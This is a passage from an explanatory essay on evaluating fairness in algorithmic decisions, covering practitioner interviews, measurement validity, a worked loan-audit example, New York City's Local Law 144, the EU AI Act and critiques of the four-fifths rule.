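It also performed poorly when serious bias was rare. The version with thresholds calibrated in advance then had a 54% higher loss than the best possible rule, because it waited too long for evidence. For the same reason, a small minority could wait years while an organisation collects data. For rare but serious harms, Fan and Wang suggest borrowing data from elsewhere, sampling more people from small groups, or taking precautions before the evidence is complete.

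## Interviews, surveys and working practice: fitting the evaluation to the application

All these methods require someone to choose a metric and collect the data for it. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, asked people who build commercial products how they do this. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 large companies and then surveyed 267 practitioners.

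Of the roughly 70 respondents who answered a question about fairness metrics, only 23% said it was very accurate that their team had any. Many teams learned of problems from customers or the press. About half of respondents said their teams often discovered serious problems only after release, despite having tested the product on users.

The interviewees described several obstacles:

- They often didn't know which group people belonged to. US schools typically don't let companies collect such data on individual pupils. One team knew the make-up of whole schools, but its product might be in use only in classes for gifted pupils. A team working on hiring built a tool that guessed sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, found it unreliable and dropped it.
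- Published metrics mostly concern who gets a job or a loan. Many interviewees worked on chatbots, search engines or image captions, where the harm may be a demeaning association.
- Teams didn't know which groups to check. An image captioning system kept misidentifying celebrities from some countries, and nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like.
- Employers rarely rewarded the work. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness high priority, and 36% said it gave it none.

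Researchers usually take the data as given and change the model, but the practitioners surveyed more often changed the data. Among those whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data.

These interviews are good evidence that the obstacles existed in 2019, but the percentages don't describe the whole industry. Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and approached teams whose products had received bad press, so their participants may have cared more about fairness than most. Others refused to take part because they feared more bad press. Self-reports also can't show how unfair the products were. Half of the respondents who answered the question said their team had never found a fairness problem, but 80% of those suspected there were some.

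For the bachelor's thesis *Who Cares About Fairness* at Delft University of Technology, Biedma Nunez (2022) also watched practitioners at work. The 30 participants, from 16 countries, examined medical data with built-in problems such as missing values and duplicate records. Most wanted to work closely with experts in the field. They disagreed about whether training data should contain equal numbers from each group or match the real population. One participant pointed out that fairness toolkits, software that calculates metrics and applies corrections, don't help people find harms they aren't already aware of.

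Participants who were new to demographic parity first thought it was a good sign of fairness. After Biedma Nunez explained its weaknesses, all of them rejected it. This suggests that opinions in such interviews depend partly on what the interviewer has just explained. The thesis also compares practitioners by background, but these comparisons are weak. The gender comparison, for example, includes only six women and 24 men.

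### Metrics chosen by habit

Published studies rarely show that their fairness metrics suit the application. Putman, Lewis and Rudoler's *How is fairness measured in practice?* reviewed 312 articles from 2015 to early 2025 about the fairness of predictions on real data. The articles used 144 different metrics, with a median of three per article. Three quarters justified their choice only by citing earlier work that had used the same metric, and just 5% gave evidence that the metric suited the new application.

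Only eight articles compared an algorithm with human judgement, although an organisation needs that comparison to decide whether an algorithm should replace its staff's decisions. Two articles consulted people who use the algorithm, and none consulted the people it scores. Some researchers may have consulted people without reporting it, since Putman and colleagues could count only what the articles mention. Even so, readers of these articles can't tell whether the metric measures anything that matters to the people affected.

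### Checking what a number measures

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach addressed this problem in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), using methods that psychologists developed for tests of intelligence and personality. Nobody can observe creditworthiness or job performance directly, so developers measure something else and assume that it is close enough. Jacobs and Wallach recommend testing that assumption. Suppose a lender counts a borrower as creditworthy if every payment arrives on time. It could check:

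- Reliability: do two employees who read the same payment history give it the same label?
- Content validity: does the measure cover everything relevant? This one ignores people who pay late but in full.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other evidence, such as whether the person repaid other loans?
- Discriminant validity: does it partly measure something else, such as whether an employer pays wages on a fixed day?
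- Consequential validity: what happens when people use it? If one late payment rules out future loans, some borrowers may turn to more expensive lenders.

A check of convergent validity showed that the scores from the hospital algorithm that predicted costs disagreed with medical records. Questions of validity also apply to fairness metrics, so a company that reports equal selection rates should be able to explain why equal rates would be fair for the decision it is making.

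### Separating the rules from their application

*Fairness On The Ground*, by Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), describes how a team at Facebook evaluated its products. They divide the questions into three levels. At the product level, they ask whether the product's goals are fair and whose interests come first. At the policy level, they ask whether its rules, such as a ban on bullying, suit the experiences of different groups. At the implementation level, they ask whether models and staff apply those rules equally well to everyone. Separating the levels helps a company send each problem to someone who can fix it, since retraining a model can't repair a badly written policy.

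For implementation, they begin with the costs of mistakes. In their example, a doctor considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy. If c is this cost ratio, the total cost is lowest when the doctor treats everyone whose chance of cancer is above:

cut-off = 1 / (1 + c)

With c = 4, the cut-off is 20% for both women and men. In the example, this rule misses 22% of the women with cancer but 43% of the men with cancer, because more of these men are in low-risk categories. To equalise these rates, the doctor would have to give chemotherapy to men it is more likely to harm than help, or withhold it from women who need it.

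The formula also gives the cost ratio implied by existing decisions. Suppose a hospital treats women in risk categories where at least one in four has cancer, and men in those where at least one in six does. Its decisions then imply a cost ratio of 3 for women and 5 for men. If nobody intended this difference, the hospital should correct it. Bakalar and colleagues make the same check on a model by estimating how often the predicted outcome is true in each group among cases close to the model's cut-off.

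They assess human labellers separately. These are the people who judge, for example, whether posts break the bullying rules, and whose judgements train the model. The method comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that distinguishes how well people recognise something from how much evidence they demand. Here is an invented example:

| Author of the post | Violating posts removed | Acceptable posts removed | Ability to tell them apart | Evidence demanded |
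|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Group B | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |

To get the last two columns, the analyst converts both removal rates into positions on a standard bell curve. The difference between the positions measures how well the labellers recognise violations, and the negative of their average measures how much evidence they demand before removing a post. The labellers recognise violations equally well in both groups but remove group B's posts on weaker evidence. A model trained on these labels would probably do the same, and a test against the same labels would miss it. Checking the labellers therefore requires correct answers from another source, such as a panel of experts.

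Equal cut-offs can seriously disadvantage a group when the model has less information about it. Suppose 70% of both women and men repay their loans, and a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. The lender has detailed records on men but none on women, so its model gives every woman a score of 70%. The women's scores are accurate on average and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet no woman gets a loan. An auditor who checks cut-offs should therefore also check how well the model distinguishes good from bad risks within each group.

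### Checking the whole process

A fair model may also be one step in an unfair process. In this invented example, each step passes the four-fifths rule on its own:

| Step | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant completes the form | 90% | 75% | 0.83 |
| Model approves | 60% | 56% | 0.93 |
| Loan officer confirms | 95% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Applicant gets a loan | 51% | 38% | 0.74 |

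The largest gap arises before the model receives any data, perhaps because the form asks for a document that fewer people in group B have. An audit that examined only the model or excluded incomplete forms would miss this gap. Biedma Nunez notes that most fairness toolkits ignore or delete records with missing values.

Problems in the data can also be easier to find than problems in the model. One team in Holstein and colleagues' study designed its test images to reveal bias and found that its captioning system often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team traced the error to an imbalance in the training images.

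### A worked example: small loans

A lender could combine these methods to check whether it treats women and men fairly. In this example, which uses invented figures, the lender offers six-month loans of €500 and uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of default.

1. Name the harm. A wrong refusal may leave someone unable to pay an urgent bill, while a loan that someone can't repay leaves them in debt. After talking to borrowers and debt advisers, the lender decides that an unpaid loan is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, for both sexes. It therefore lends to people whose chance of default is below 20%.

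2. Define the decision. The audit covers the final answer, after a loan officer has reviewed the model's recommendation. The lender records both, so that it can tell whether the model or the officers caused a gap.

3. Choose the unit of analysis. This is every application for this type of loan in one year. Adding car loans could hide a gap, as pooling did in the pymetrics data.

4. Choose the outcome measure. The lender counts a loan as repaid if the borrower has paid in full within 90 days of the last due date. To learn about people it would normally refuse, it also lends to a small random share of them.

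5. Choose the metric. The lender compares default rates among borrowers just inside the cut-off, whose estimated chance of default is between 15% and 20%. If 18% of these men default but only 10% of the women, the lender is stricter with women. It also reports approval rates, and the share of people able to repay whom it approves, in case the model knows less about one sex.

6. Set the tolerance before seeing the results. The lender allows a gap of 5 points in default rates. This is a more generous tolerance than it may sound. Lending to men up to a 20% chance of default but to women only up to 15% implies that an unpaid loan is 4 times as bad as a wrong refusal for men, but 5.7 times as bad for women.

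7. Work out the sample. With 1,400 borrowers of each sex just inside the cut-off, the margin of error is about 3 points. A measured gap of up to 2 points passes, a gap above 8 fails, and anything in between calls for more data. If one applicant in ten falls in this range, the audit needs 14,000 applicants of each sex. A small lender may have to report that its result is inconclusive.

8. Decide what triggers a new audit. The lender repeats the audit when it changes the model or the cut-off, when a marketing campaign changes who applies, or when officers start to overrule the model more often for one sex. Repayment results take nine months, so it also checks approval rates every month and investigates if the gap moves by more than 3 points.

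An auditor can settle the seventh step with statistics, but most of the others require a judgement about what matters. A public agency that offers subsidised loans might reasonably choose equal approval rates instead, and the same records could then lead to the opposite conclusion. Writing the choices down in advance prevents the lender from picking whichever metric makes it look best.

### New York City's audit law

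A law that requires audits settles some of these choices for everyone. New York City's Local Law 144, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the United States, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

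*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains what an audit must contain. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor reports selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median. In both cases, the auditor also calculates impact ratios. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can still comply.

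The median can be a misleading cut-off. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions, with one group's mean a fifth of a standard deviation lower. At the median, 54% of one group and 46% of the other pass, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, it invites about 6.1% of one group and 4.0% of the other, a ratio of 0.66.

The city's rules also allow several employers to rely on one audit that pools their data, which helps vendors and small employers but can hide a disparity at a single company. Gerchick and colleagues found that it was often unclear how the data in an audit had been combined. Some audits used test data instead of records of real applicants.

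Missing data can change the result too. Suppose a tool selects 220 of 400 men, 200 of 400 women, and 100 of 200 people whose sex is unknown. Among people whose sex is known, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.91. If all the selected people in the unknown group were men and all the rejected ones women, the true ratio would be 0.63. This is an extreme case, but after allowing for missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that many audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule.

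Researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found 44 reports covering 116 audits from the law's first 16 months. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published one, although nearly all of them use software to manage applications. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

The other 98% didn't necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. A missing audit may mean that a company uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. An earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues describe calls this "null compliance". It found 13 audit reports, in which 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8. That figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results have the most reason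 to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them.

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144* states that the city identified no violations between July 2023 and June 2025. These counts of the city's violations may differ because a potential violation is not a formal finding. The city had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced.

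In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the responsible agency to enforce the laws it oversees more aggressively under a new commissioner, with more money and staff. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but those audits would still use the median and could still pool data from several employers.

### European duties

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, use data that represent the intended population well enough, and monitor the system after its release. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But the Act doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or a maximum gap, so the lender in the example would still have to choose and defend its own.

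Under the text adopted in 2024, most of these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The date that applies to providers depends on the outcome of that proposal.

### The four-fifths rule as a target

Many developers of hiring tools aim for an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, argue against this, partly because the rule was never a legal test of discrimination. US agencies introduced it to decide which employers to investigate. Courts have accepted some cases with ratios above 0.8 and rejected some with ratios below it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's plan to rescind its guidelines had gone to the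 White House for review. This plan makes the rule an even less secure legal defence.

The rule also gives odd results across employers with different hiring rates. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails, with a ratio of 0.75. One that hires 90% and 73% passes, with a ratio of 0.81, although the gap in percentage points is 34 times as large.

Raghavan and Kim's main objection concerns developers who build a model to pass the selection-rate test. A court examines past decisions about real applicants, but a developer has to guess who will apply and can choose convenient test data. Suppose a model selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women in a test set, a ratio of 0.70. If the developer adds 15 highly qualified women and the model selects them all, the ratio rises to 0.87, although the model hasn't changed. A developer can also choose a cut-off at which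 selection rates are equal, even though the model ranks most women below most men. If a recruiter then interviews people in order of rank, passing the test does little to protect those women.

Selection rates also don't measure accuracy, since a model that picks people at random passes a test based on them. Developers can measure accuracy because their training data usually contain outcomes. Raghavan and Kim want audits before release to report how accurate the model is overall and in each group, and whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in every group. They also want employers to remain open to legal challenge after passing an audit, because immunity would reward employers for choosing favourable data.

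Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that simple rules have advantages. An auditor can calculate selection rates for everyone who applied, including people whose later performance nobody will observe. The calculation also doesn't use performance labels, which may be biased. If a company has long given women unfairly low performance ratings, a model that predicts those ratings can look accurate for both sexes, but the gap in selection rates can still alert an auditor. And since several models are often about equally accurate, pressure to narrow the gap can lead a company to choose a less discriminatory one without losing much accuracy.

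The two positions are compatible if the rule is used as a warning and not as a target. A low ratio among real applicants is a good reason to ask an employer for an explanation. A high ratio in a developer's own test is much weaker evidence. For example, some pymetrics models passed before release but later had adverse impact.

### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Raghavan and Kim also describe parity tests as aspirational, because they point towards a society without large differences between groups. Some philosophers object to this approach. Political philosophers distinguish ideal theory, which describes a fully just society, from non-ideal theory, which asks what people should do in an unjust one. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argue that much fairness research repeats a mistake of ideal theory by taking one feature of a just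 world, such as equal selection rates, and treating any distance from it as the injustice to remove. This leaves out how the gap arose, who is responsible for it, and how closing it would affect people.

In lending, for example, a group may have a low approval rate because past discrimination kept its members from building wealth, or because the lender has poor data about them. Better data would help in the second case but not in the first. Closing a gap between groups can even hurt the people it is meant to help. Bakalar and colleagues cite research finding that, in some lending situations, equalising the rate at which lenders turn away good borrowers would predictably lower some African American borrowers' credit scores.

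One reply is that ideal and non-ideal theory answer different questions. An ideal criterion specifies what full fairness would look like, and people need some idea of this to recognise a gap as a problem. Deciding what a particular lender should do about the gap requires evidence about causes and consequences. On this view, the criteria are sound, but it is a mistake to treat them as instructions.

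The reply defends the criteria as descriptions of a goal, but it doesn't show that getting closer to parity is always an improvement. If a lender gives members of a poorer group loans they can't repay, approval rates move closer together, but many of those borrowers end up worse off. The lender therefore needs to forecast how the change would affect borrowers before using parity to guide a decision, and later check whether the forecast was right.
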